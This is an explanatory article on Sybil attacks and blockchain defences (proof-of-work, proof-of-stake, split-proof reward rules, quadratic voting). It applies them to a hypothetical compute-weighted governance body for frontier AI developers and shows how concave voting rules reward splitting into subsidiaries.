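# Sybil Resistance in Blockchains and in Compute-Weighted Governance of Frontier AI

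## What fake identities and votes weighted by computing power are

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence or benefits meant for separate parties. For example, a person might open fifty accounts to swing an online poll, or a firm might enter a licence lottery through fifty shell companies. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

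Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, are especially vulnerable to this problem because anyone can join under as many names as they like. Their designers mostly gave up on counting names and instead tied influence over the ledger to something scarce, such as computing power or money put at risk, so using fifty names on one machine gives no more influence than using one. A body that oversees the most powerful ("frontier") AI systems could likewise be compute-weighted, giving each member votes, or a share of a common pool of chips, in proportion to the computing power it holds. Whether this would stop an AI developer, or a cartel of developers, from multiplying its influence depends on the assumptions behind the blockchain method, many of which come from a short paper about peer-to-peer networks.

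### Why fake identities are hard to keep out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines systems in which computers deal with each other directly, with no central server. Users of such systems protect themselves through redundancy. For example, they store a file with several strangers so that no single stranger can destroy it. This works only if the strangers are in fact different parties. The paper distinguishes between an entity, which is the actual party, and an identity, which is the name that party presents and the only one of the two that a remote computer can observe.

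Without a trusted authority to certify that each identity belongs to a different entity, one entity can always pass for several, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that no large system could meet. This result is stronger because it holds even in a model that favors the defenders, where every message arrives and nobody can jam the network.

Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers directly by setting each of them a task that one entity could not do twice at the same time, such as a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully busy for a minute. But the weakest honest participant must be able to complete the task, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can hold ρ identities (rounded down). The tests also have to run simultaneously. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzle under one name, then again under the next, and continue indefinitely.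 Testing storage works a little better than testing computing speed in this respect, since the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of data that the newcomer promised to store, but the test then takes up most of the newcomer's disk.

The alternative is to accept a newcomer when *q* existing members vouch for it. A group of *q* attackers can then vouch for as many invented names as it likes, and a smaller group can do the same if it has enough resources to pass as *q* members first. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different name to each batch of *q* members. With 100 honest members and *q* = 5, that allows 20 names.

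To rule all this out, everyone would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test everyone simultaneously, and vouchers would have to outnumber attackers in the whole system. Douceur concludes that for large systems these conditions are neither "justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements".

The obvious solution is to have a trusted authority certify identities, and many systems rely on one implicitly. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified machines partly by internet address, and so relied on ICANN, the organisation that oversees those addresses. Another platform tied each machine to a key built into its hardware, and so relied on the company behind the hardware. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur offers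 no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which may be slow and expensive, and somebody has to notice and revoke lost or stolen identities.

A designer can also accept that parties with more resources will have more votes. If a party with ρ times the resources can always obtain ρ identities, the designer may as well give it ρ votes under one identity. Blockchains work on roughly this principle. The vote total then measures the resources behind a position, not how many parties support it.

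### Keys, companies and controllers

On a network, an identity is usually a cryptographic key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that is shared. The holder of the private key can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning the private key. Douceur describes a short fingerprint of the public key as a straightforward form of identity. Nobody else can forge this fingerprint, and it stays the same from one conversation to the next.

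Making a new key pair takes a large random number and a little arithmetic. A laptop can produce thousands in a few minutes, and no registrar has to approve them. Cryptocurrency users consider this a feature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to open accounts without registration or identification among the technology's characteristics. Signatures can show that two messages came from holders of the same key, but they give no evidence that two keys have different holders.

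A legal company is an identity that takes more work and money to create. Somebody has to file papers, name directors and pay a fee, and the company then has a public record. But one parent can own any number of companies, and a contract or a large loan can give control of a company to someone who does not own it. In a vote among supposedly separate parties, what matters is therefore the controller, meaning the person, company or state that decides how one or more members act. The controller is also the hardest of these to identify. If a developer has three subsidiaries and each uses a hundred keys, an official who checks the keys against the company register will correctly find three genuine companies, but the developer controls all of them.

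### Why AI policy looks to compute

In AI, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. People measure it in chips held or in operations performed, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

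Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard case for governing AI through compute. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but compute is hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power, governments can keep chips from particular buyers, officials can measure and report amounts of compute, and very few companies make the chips. Belfield compares the number of manufacturers with that in nuclear technology, where each item on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

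Regulators can use compute to see who is building what, to steer chips towards some uses, and to enforce rules. So far they have usually set a threshold, as in the EU's AI Act, and a developer that trains a model with more compute than that takes on extra duties. Compute is only a proxy for what regulators care about, which is what a model can do, but Belfield points out that they can know the compute before training and often learn what the model can do only afterwards.

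Weighting votes by computing power is attractive because a new key costs almost nothing while a data centre full of AI chips costs billions, so nobody can gain voting weight overnight. One early reason for caution is that accurate measurement matters more for a compute-weighted vote than for a threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governance would require. Another is that such a vote gives the most say to the biggest developers, who most need oversight. Sastry and colleagues themselves name concentration of power as a risk of governing through compute, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a resource so easy to meter and to deny tends by default to end up enclosed by a few owners.

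### No public body votes by compute

As of December 2026, no public AI oversight body weights its members' votes by the compute they hold. States lead the international frameworks mapped in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). American and European programmes provide public computing power on a large scale, but their users do not govern them. A new international body has only been proposed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members in September to consider one that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The US, China and the UK did not sign. Outside government, at least one working system, the blockchain network Gonka, weights its participants' votes by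 AI computing power.

Weighted voting is old and fairly common. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough review by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, reports that about a fifth of intergovernmental organisations used it in the period after the Second World War. The World Bank weights votes largely by capital, the International Monetary Fund by a quota based on the size of each economy, and the fusion project ITER by contributions. Compute is not among the criteria in the review.

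Forethought's preferred precedent is Intelsat, which the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Members' votes followed their use of the system, estimated at first from international telephone traffic. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1% of the votes, partly because the estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Important decisions needed the support of the US and of members holding another 12.5% of the votes. From 1973 a new agreement capped the US share at 40%, regardless of usage. Weighting votes by compute would probably lead to similar bargaining over what counts as a unit.

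Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) builds on this precedent and proposes the closest thing on paper to a compute-weighted body. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Under the plan, "Intelsat for AGI", a group of countries would develop AGI jointly, with votes based on equity, meaning investment. The US would hold 52%, and the other founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes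 and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

Under this plan, members would need approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, but votes would depend on money, not compute. Companies that buy equity would get profits but no votes, so a firm would gain no say by buying its shares through ten subsidiaries. The founders' two-thirds rule and the equal share per country do count members individually, but sovereign states are among the hardest identities to fake. A body whose voting members were companies would lose that protection. The plan's author calls it work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", so the percentages matter less than the structure.

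Other proposals give compute a large role but leave the decisions to governments. *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* (Behrens, Janků and colleagues, 2024) calls on the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium. Owners of large clusters would have to verify their users' identities and report their location, capacity and users to a global registry. A later organisation might manage access to compute directly. Member states would govern the consortium together, and the proposal doesn't mention allocating votes by chips held. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets limits in FLOP and lets any member of its executive council veto the technical body's decisions. For a joint project between the US and its allies, Belfield doubts that there would be voting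 and expects the US to consult the others and then decide.

### Five members and three reasons to split

No compute-weighted body governs frontier AI, so this example is imaginary. Five member companies, A, B, C, D and E, hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of compute, 100 in all. If A sets up four subsidiaries and spreads its chips evenly, it becomes five companies with 8 units each. Each is as large as E, an honest member, so no entry test based on compute can admit E and keep them out. This is Douceur's first point with ρ = 5.

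What A gets from the split depends on the rule it faces:

| A's aim | Rule | A as one company | A as five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More votes | One vote per member | 1 vote of 5 | 5 votes of 9 |
| A larger allocation | 90 new units, shared equally among members | 18 units | 50 units |
| Escape from a threshold | Safety duties for members above 10 units | Duties apply | Duties apply to none of the five |

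Votes are the classic case, and with five of nine A controls the body.

The allocation case involves no vote. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable annual allowances for the computing power that companies use to run AI models for consumers. It rejects equal allowances per company because they would be unfair to a firm with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, compared with a much smaller one, such as Harvey AI. Equal allowances would also have encouraged companies to split, since each part would get a full allowance. Under the formula the paper prefers, a company's allowance is its use in FLOP, times an efficiency benchmark, times an adjustment factor, so splitting a company in two leaves the total unchanged so long as the factor stays the same. The factor might change, because regulators could lower it for monopolistic conduct, and a company that has split may look less like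 a monopoly.

The third aim, looking small, arises because the same scheme applies only to companies above a certain level of FLOP use. A can divide its chips among subsidiaries, or its AI workloads among accounts, providers or periods, a practice known as compute structuring. If votes were strictly proportional to compute, A would have 40 of 100 however many companies it registered, but it could still get under the threshold.

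## How proof-of-work and proof-of-stake remove the gain from splitting

Bitcoin, whose design comes from Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), was the first large system to give influence in strict proportion to a resource. Under the same rule, company A would have 40 votes no matter how many subsidiaries it registered.

The owner of an electronic coin can sign it over to two people, so someone has to establish which payment came first. A bank could do this by keeping the only ledger. Nakamoto wanted strangers to agree on a shared ledger without a bank, which amounts to a running vote on the order of payments. If each internet address had one vote, anyone who could obtain many addresses could control the result. Nakamoto's paper therefore proposes a procedure that is "essentially one-CPU-one-vote", where a CPU is a computer's main processor.

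### Proof-of-work

Proof-of-work relies on a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a number of fixed length. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long and looks random. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated result. Participants called miners gather recent payments into a block, then add a link to the previous block and a number they can change freely, called the nonce. They try one nonce after another until the block's hash begins with a required number of zero bits.

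Nobody knows a faster way to find a solution than trial and error. If the rule requires *k* zero bits, each try has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of success, so a solution takes 2ᵏ tries on average, while anyone can check it by computing a single hash. Bitcoin's miners made more than 10²¹ tries per second (one "zettahash") in the week to October 22, 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). At one block every ten minutes, that is about 6 × 10²³ tries per block, which corresponds to roughly 79 zero bits.

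When more machines join, solutions come faster, and the software makes the puzzle harder until blocks return to their usual pace. The software also makes the puzzle easier when machines leave. ChinaTechNews's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reported that difficulty fell by about a fifth between November 2025 and late July 2026 because some miners shut down and others moved their power supply to AI data centres. A miner's machines therefore earn it a share of a fixed output, so nobody would earn more coins if every miner doubled its hardware.

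A miner that finds a solution sends the block to the other computers on the network. They check the hash and the payments, and those that accept the block start building the next one on top of it. The first entry in the block pays newly created coins to whoever made it. If two miners find solutions at almost the same moment, the ledger briefly has two branches, until one contains more work and everyone moves to it.

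Mining has no shortcuts, so every hash is equally likely to succeed, and a miner that has been trying for an hour is no closer to finding a block than one that has just started. A miner that computes a share *p* of all the hashes therefore has a chance *p* of finding the next block, provided that miners publish their blocks as soon as they find them. If it divides its machines equally among *n* keys, each key has a chance of *p*/*n*, and their combined chance is still *p*. The same is true if it divides them unequally. If the puzzle instead took a fixed amount of calculation, the fastest machine would finish first every time.

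Douceur found that when puzzles serve as entry tests, an attacker can solve them under one name after another. Bitcoin also avoids this problem. A Bitcoin miner hashes data that include the link to the previous block and a summary of the payments, among them the miner's own reward. Work done for one key therefore can't be used for another, and it becomes useless as soon as somebody else finds a block.

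To undo a payment, an attacker has to build a rival branch and overtake the honest one. Nakamoto treats this as a gambling problem in which the attacker has a share *q* of the hash power, less than half, and starts *z* blocks behind. The probability of ever catching up is (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᶻ. With 30% of the hash power and ten blocks to make up, that is about 1 in 4,800. The probability depends on the attacker's total share, so splitting that share among more keys does not raise it. The protection weakens quickly as *q* approaches one half. A seller who wants less than a 0.1% risk of losing a payment has to wait for 5 further blocks if the attacker has 10% of the hash power, 24 if it has 30%, and 340 (more than two days) if it has 45%.

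### Proof-of-stake

Ethereum, another large blockchain, switched from proof-of-work to proof-of-stake in September 2022. Under proof-of-stake, influence depends on money that participants lock up. Ethereum.org's *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes the steps. A participant deposits at least 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) to activate a validator, in effect a key that can propose blocks and vote on them. Time is divided into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. In every slot, a random draw picks one validator to propose a block and a committee of others to vote on it. Each validator votes once per epoch.

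When every validator had exactly 32 ETH at stake, each had the same chance of proposing a block, and a large holder simply ran many validators. The Ethereum improvement proposal *EIP-7251* changed the rule so that a single validator can count for anything from 32 to 2,048 ETH. *The Ethereum Ecosystem*, from How Crypto Works, explains that a validator's votes, rewards and penalties grow in proportion to its stake. Its chance of proposing a block does too. A holder with a share *p* of all the stake therefore has the same influence with one validator or with hundreds, apart from rounding and the 32 ETH minimum.

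In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the network, began staking about 70,000 ETH. Its *Treasury Staking Initiative* (2026) explains that it needed only about 35 keys because of the higher limit. With 32 ETH per key, it would have needed about 2,190 for the same total weight. A contributor to the *Simplified Active Validator Cap and Rotation Proposal* calculated that a million validators with 32 ETH each could consolidate into about 15,625 without changing anyone's stake.

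Validators settle the ledger by voting on checkpoints, one at the start of each epoch. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with at least two thirds of all the stake have voted for the link between it and the next one. Validators with more than a third of the stake can therefore stop any checkpoint from becoming final by withholding their votes. If that continues for more than four epochs, the software gradually drains the deposits of validators who are not voting with the majority, until the majority again has two thirds of the stake.

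The other meaning concerns fraud. Two conflicting checkpoints can both become final only if each gets votes from two thirds of the stake, so validators with at least one third of the stake must have voted for both. Validators sign their votes, so anyone who has a validator's two contradictory votes can prove the offence. Ethereum's software then destroys part or all of the offender's deposit, which is called slashing, and expels the validator. It does the same to a validator that proposes two blocks in one slot.

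A validator slashed alone loses around 1% of its stake, but the loss grows with the number of validators slashed at about the same time and can reach 100%. Splitting stake across a thousand keys therefore doesn't protect a holder who cheats with all of them at once. Slashing doesn't require knowing who owns the keys, because the proof is two contradictory messages signed by the same key. It can't punish misconduct that produces no such proof, such as omitting someone's payments from blocks.

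### Free names and costly influence

Under proof-of-work and proof-of-stake, an attacker can split into many identities at negligible cost. A Bitcoin key is free. An Ethereum validator needs 32 ETH, but somebody who already has 2,048 ETH in one validator can split it into 64 without any more money. The formal model in *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets an attacker create any number of identities at negligible cost. The paper also gives the common but less accurate description of the standard defence, which is that it makes identity costly by tying it to a scarce resource.

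Proof-of-work and proof-of-stake remove the gain from splitting because they have a property that Maleki and colleagues call additivity of influence. If *f* converts an amount of the resource into weight, and a holder divides a total among several identities in amounts *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, additivity means that *f*(*r*₁) + *f*(*r*₂) + … = *f*(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …), so the holder's weight depends only on the total. A rule that gave each member votes equal to the square root of its holding would not be additive, because a single holding of 100 would have 10 votes, while four holdings of 25 would have 20 between them.

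The cost of stake depends on the total amount, and dividing it among more keys does not lower that cost. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reported that validators had a record 43.8 million ETH at stake at the end of September 2026. A third of that is 14.6 million ETH, worth about $34 billion at $2,350 each, roughly the price that autumn.

Maleki and colleagues point out that much of this cost is paid only once. Miners have to keep paying for electricity, but they can reuse their hardware every round and move it between identities, as stakers can with their money. The researchers' model ignores wear and the interest the money could earn elsewhere, so it understates the cost of keeping influence. Still, AI chips would be reusable in the same way as mining hardware, so a company that bought a large voting share could keep it for years and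 rearrange it among subsidiaries at will.

If owners had to spend resources on each extra name, an observer could treat a long list of names as weak evidence of many owners. When names are free and carry no advantage, their number depends on bookkeeping, privacy or choice of software. Nakamoto, for example, recommends a new key for every transaction solely for privacy.

### How many miners and validators are there?

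Because weight is additive, miners also gain no weight by merging, but merging does make their income steadier. A miner with a hundred-thousandth of the hash power would find a block about once every two years, so most small miners join a pool, which combines their work and pays them regularly. Bitcoin Optech explains that the pool usually sends its members a short template for the next block and they do the hashing. The pool's operator therefore chooses which payments go into the block, although thousands of other people may own the machines.

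Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* covered 1,008 blocks, about a week's worth, in early October 2026. Foundry USA found 26.6% of them, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%, leaving about a quarter for everyone else. These figures may overstate the number of separate block producers. Using a method described in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), the pseudonymous developer b10c compared the jobs that pools sent to their members. Several smaller pools were sending much the same block templates as AntPool, which suggested that they were passing on AntPool's work under their own names.

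mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists eleven pools, including AntPool, that it assumes belong to this group. Six of them appear by name in the October figures, with 31.8% of the blocks between them. If the grouping still held, AntPool was a larger producer than Foundry, and the two together made 58% of the blocks. The evidence is circumstantial, and it comes from messages between pools and miners. The blockchain itself gives no sign of the arrangement, because the smaller pools went on labelling blocks as their own and collecting the rewards at their usual addresses.

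The extra labels don't give AntPool a better chance of finding a block, but they hide how close one producer may be to a dangerous share. The group had about 40% of the hash power in May 2024, and b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) notes that a pool of that size has roughly an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks. b10c writes "We can't know" how many distinct producers exist, though six of them were making more than 95% of the blocks. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, reported that Binance would close its pool in November and that its miners were likely to move to larger ones. But Binance Pool is among the eleven, so its closure may not have reduced the number of distinct producers.

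Ethereum publishes every validator's key and balance, but the validators' owners are just as hard to count. The Block's *Ethereum staking sees institutional return as validator exit queue collapses* reported 975,088 active validators in January 2026 and gave estimates of who ran them, based on labels that an outside data service had attached to the keys. By those labels, the exchange Coinbase held 5.12% of the stake. Coinbase's own *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* put its share at 12.16%. The two figures are months apart and may use different definitions, so the gap is not a reliable measure of error. Coinbase has also promised never to exceed 30%, which outsiders would have trouble checking without its help.

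Figment, another staking company, reported 6.26% for the second quarter, compared with 4.12% under the January labels. Figment also runs validators for Lido, which pools deposits from many people and distributes them among professional operators, so outsiders may well count some of Figment's validators as Lido's.

Lido could be counted as one party if the decision at hand depends on who allocates stake, or as dozens if it depends on who runs the validators. Four Pillars found that Lido accounted for 20.7% of all staked ETH in June 2026, far more than Coinbase. Lido reported that at the end of 2025 its 36 main operators each ran about 6,967 validators, or 0.71% of the network's total. The operators run the machines that vote, but holders of Lido's own token decide how much stake each operator receives and can reduce it to zero.

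Lido has also had to start vetting some stakers, which Ethereum doesn't do. It offers independent stakers better terms, including a higher share of the rewards on their first 16 validators. Anyone who could pass for ten independent stakers would get those terms on 160 validators, so Lido examines applicants. By January 2026 it had evaluated 482 applications and approved 345, and its *Staking Modules Updates* from August announced further rounds of assessment. Ethereum can ignore identities because its rewards depend on stake, whereas Lido wanted to reward independence, which can't be determined from stake.

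### The same argument with AI compute

The case for doing without identity checks has three premises:

1. The total weight of a holding is the same however its owner divides it (the additivity premise).
2. The resource is scarce, others can check it cheaply, and only one party gets credit for each unit (the counting premise).
3. Those who hold most of the weight follow the rules, or lose by breaking them (the honest-majority premise).

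If the first two hold, extra names add no weight. If the third also holds, the result is sound no matter who is behind the names, so a body that votes this way does not need to find out. Nakamoto draws a similar conclusion for Bitcoin, whose participants "do not need to be identified".

The third premise has a problem. Nakamoto's condition is that honest participants have more computing power than "any cooperating group of attacker nodes". Someone can assume this without knowing who the participants are, but checking it requires knowing which of them are cooperating, and the tally of hash power doesn't show that. For example, it doesn't show whether AntPool is cooperating with its possible partners.

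With AI compute in place of hash power, additivity is the easiest premise to keep because it depends on how the founders write the rules. They can give one vote per unit of compute. They would also have to avoid duties that begin above a certain size and provisions that count members, such as an equal minimum allocation or a veto for a given number of companies. There are good reasons for such rules, including the founders' two-thirds rule in Forethought's plan, but each makes it matter again whether compute is held under one identity or several.

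AI chips are scarce, but they are harder to count than Bitcoin hashes or Ethereum stake. A Bitcoin hash is itself evidence of work, which anyone can check in one step, and Ethereum records stake on the same ledger that counts it. A data centre's ordinary work produces no comparable proof. The owner of the chips, the cloud company that runs them and the developer that rents them might each report the same chips as their own, whereas a Bitcoin miner's work includes the address that will receive the reward. A compute-weighted body would have to set up this bookkeeping itself, and might first have to establish who the owner, the operator and the tenant are.

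The honest-majority premise is the hardest to carry over from blockchains to AI governance. Nakamoto argues that a greedy miner with most of the hash power would earn more by following the rules than by undermining "the validity of his own wealth". Ethereum also destroys the deposits of validators who sign contradictory messages. An AI developer's chips would keep their value if the oversight body failed, and might become more useful to the developer. The body could demand a deposit, but it would also need a definition of misconduct as clear as Ethereum's.

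Even a dishonest majority has limited power on a blockchain. Every participant's software checks each block against fixed rules, so a miner with 60% of the hash power can take back its own recent payments but cannot spend other people's coins. There is no such test for whether a new AI model is safe to release, and the majority's vote is final on such questions. In the imaginary body, A and B together have 65 of the 100 votes and can win any decision that needs a simple majority. The tally would look the same if A secretly controlled B.

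## Which voting and allocation rules reward splitting

Whether the additivity premise holds depends on the weight rule, the function that turns a member's compute into votes or a share of a common pool. The founders of a compute-weighted body could choose an additive rule, but many people would want one that limits the largest developers' influence, and such rules nearly always reward splitting.

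A rule is split-proof if nobody can gain by dividing a holding among several identities, and merge-proof if separate parties can't gain by pooling their holdings under one identity. The usual terms in blockchain papers are "Sybil-proof" and "collusion-proof".

### Five rules applied to the five members

In the imaginary body, A holds 40 units of compute, B 25, C 15, D 12 and E 8. Under a linear rule, every unit adds the same number of votes. Under a concave rule, such as the square root, each extra unit adds fewer votes than the one before, and under a convex rule, such as the square, it adds more. Under a capped rule, units above a limit add no votes. Under one-member-one-vote, each member has one vote regardless of size.

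A's share of the votes, if it divides its 40 units equally, would be:

| Rule | A as one company | A as four | A as ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Square root | 29% | 45% | 57% |
| Capped at 30 units | 33% | 40% | 40% |
| One member, one vote | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| Square | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The square-root rule looks like a good compromise only if A remains a single company. If A splits its 40 units equally among *n* companies, they have *n* × √(40/*n*) = √(40*n*) votes between them, which grows without limit as *n* increases. With six companies, A has a majority. The cap fails with only two, because each holds 20 units, which is under the limit, and A gets its full 40% back.

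A concave rule that gives zero votes for zero compute always has this problem, because half a holding carries at least half the votes. The same reasoning applies to caps and to one-member-one-vote, which are concave rules in a looser sense. Under a convex rule, half a holding carries at most half the votes, so splitting never gains votes, but A gets 60% of the votes with 40% of the compute. A minimum size has a similar effect. If members needed at least 10 units to vote, nobody would gain by splitting, but E would have no votes until it merged with another member.

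A voting rule is additive if splitting a holding never changes its total votes. Under such a rule, twice the compute must carry exactly twice the votes, and likewise for any other multiple. Assuming that more compute never means fewer votes, the only additive rule is the linear one, in which votes equal compute multiplied by a constant.

The effect is reversed for burdens. Suppose the body charged each member a levy equal to the square of its compute divided by 100, so that larger developers paid proportionally more. A would pay 16 as one company but a total of 4 if it split equally into four.

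### Why proportional block rewards are special

The linear rule also does best in a more general analysis, where a party's share can depend on everyone's holdings in any way. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) examines how a blockchain could divide the reward for a new block among its miners. Bitcoin does this by lottery, with odds proportional to hash power, but other rules are technically possible. The software could collect many solutions to an easier puzzle, use them to estimate each miner's hash power, and pay by almost any formula.

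Chen and colleagues set five conditions for a good rule:

- No miner ever has to pay in (non-negativity).
- The expected rewards add up to exactly the reward available (strong budget balance).
- Rewards depend on hash power and not on names (symmetry).
- A miner can't gain by splitting its hash power among several keys (Sybil-proofness).
- Miners can't gain by pooling their hash power under one key (collusion-proofness).

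They proved that the proportional rule is the only one that meets all five, provided that miners care only about their average income.

The proportional rule is split-proof and merge-proof. Suppose one miner has hash power *h* and all the others together have *R*, so the miner's share is *h*/(*h* + *R*). If the miner splits into several keys with total hash power *s* ≤ *h*, their combined share is *s*/(*s* + *R*) = 1 − *R*/(*s* + *R*). This depends only on *s* and rises with it, so the miner does best by keeping *s* equal to *h*, which gives the same share as before. The same calculation applies to a merger, with *h* as the group's total before merging and *s* as its total afterwards.

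To see why no other rule works, suppose 100 miners have one unit each. By symmetry and budget balance, each must get 1/100 of the reward. Now suppose 40 of them merge into a single miner. If the rule gave this miner more than 40/100, the 40 would gain by merging. If it gave less, the miner would gain by splitting up. So it must get exactly 40/100. Chen and colleagues repeat this step for one large miner after another to cover every possible set of holdings.

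The square-root rule is merge-proof but not split-proof, as A's ten companies showed. The squared rule is split-proof but not merge-proof. In the five-member body, B and C would have 32% of the votes between them as separate companies and 47% as one. If all four of A's rivals merged, their share would rise from 40% to 69%. A body that adopted this rule to discourage fake members would also encourage real ones to merge, which an overseer of AI developers has little reason to want.

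Chen and colleagues also considered systems that may withhold part of the reward. With a slightly stronger condition against pooling, the only rules that satisfy their conditions divide a pot in proportion to hash power. The size of the pot depends on the total hash power and must never shrink as that total grows. An AI body might want to hand out less compute as the world's total rises, in order to slow a race. But if one company held all the compute, it could then get more by declaring less.

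The result also fails if miners prefer a steady income, as most people do. In that case, no rule that gives the whole reward to one randomly chosen miner can be both split-proof and merge-proof, except a rule that pays nobody. Under any split-proof rule, two half-sized miners together win no more often than one full-sized miner. If they merged and split each prize equally, they would therefore earn at least as much on average, and their income would be steadier. Paying every miner its proportional share of every reward solves this problem. A body that distributes chips therefore has a reason to divide them among its members instead of raffling whole clusters with odds proportional to compute, since a raffle would push small members into pools.

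### Splitting when every extra identity costs money

So far, this section has assumed that splitting is free. Supporters of concave rules sometimes reply that the practical cost of extra identities might discourage people from splitting. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, tested this argument on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run blockchain projects through token-holder votes.

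Most DAOs give one vote per token, which leaves control with a few large holders. A popular alternative is quadratic voting, in which *w* tokens give √*w* votes. The theory behind it assumes that each voter has a single verified identity, but on a blockchain a voter can have any number of wallets (accounts with their own keys).

In the model, an attacker has *a* tokens and wants as many votes as possible. Preparing the attack has a one-time cost of *p* tokens. Each wallet costs *s* to fill and *v* to vote with, and the DAO may require a minimum balance. The attacker decides how many wallets to open and how to divide the remaining tokens among them.

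Bennett and colleagues show that under any rule based only on wallet balances, an attacker's votes grow at least in proportion to its tokens, unless the rule gives no votes to anyone. The attacker can choose any balance that gives a wallet some votes and fill as many wallets as possible to that level. With twice the tokens, it can fill about twice as many wallets. Fees reduce the number of wallets it can fill, but that number still grows in proportion to its tokens.

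They then work out the attacker's best plan under a concave rule. For a given number of wallets, it should put the same amount in each. If one wallet held more than another, moving a token from the fuller to the emptier one would add more votes than it took away. (Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality.) What remains is to choose the number of wallets. Write *c* for *s* + *v*, the total cost of a wallet. If each wallet holds *w* tokens, the attacker can afford (*a* − *p*)/(*w* + *c*) of them, and each has √*w* votes. The product is largest when *w* equals *c*, so the attacker should put as many tokens into each wallet as the wallet costs to run. Its votes then come to

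(*a* − *p*) / (2√*c*),

give or take some rounding. An honest holder with one wallet has only √*a* votes.

Registering a company costs more than creating a wallet, but judging by the formula, the extra cost would probably do little to deter splitting. If each subsidiary cost A one unit of compute, a hundredth of the five members' total, A would get the most votes by setting up 20 companies with one unit each. Half of its compute would go on fees, but it would have 57% of the votes under the square-root rule. If a subsidiary cost a tenth of a unit, A could have 200 of them and 81% of the votes. In practice, registering a company costs a tiny fraction of the price of a cluster of AI chips.

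For evidence from real votes, Bennett and colleagues took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, in each of five DAOs. They added up the votes that the actual voters would have had under each rule, and then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to match them. The averages were:

| DAO | Cost with one vote per token | Cost with quadratic voting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
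| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

Bennett and colleagues call the ratio the Sybil amplification factor. It is higher under rules that limit large owners' voting power more strongly. When votes grew with the fourth root of a balance, an attacker could match Uniswap's voters for about $1,300, a ratio of 229,175.

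The name is slightly misleading, because the ratio combines the gain from splitting with a second effect. Quadratic voting shrinks everyone's votes, including those of the large honest holders, so the attacker has fewer votes to match. Another comparison in the same study better measures what splitting adds. On Uniswap, an attacker who kept the $74,900 in a single wallet would have about 1/259 of the votes it needed, so splitting multiplied its votes by about 259.

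The replay also keeps the honest voters' tokens in the same wallets and adds no new voters. Bennett and colleagues accept that a visible attack might bring out more defenders, but they doubt that this would close such a large gap. The defenders could also split their tokens across wallets. If everyone split in the best way, votes would again be roughly proportional to tokens, but everyone would have paid a lot in fees. A concave rule therefore limits only the large holders who stay in one wallet because they are honest or slow to split.

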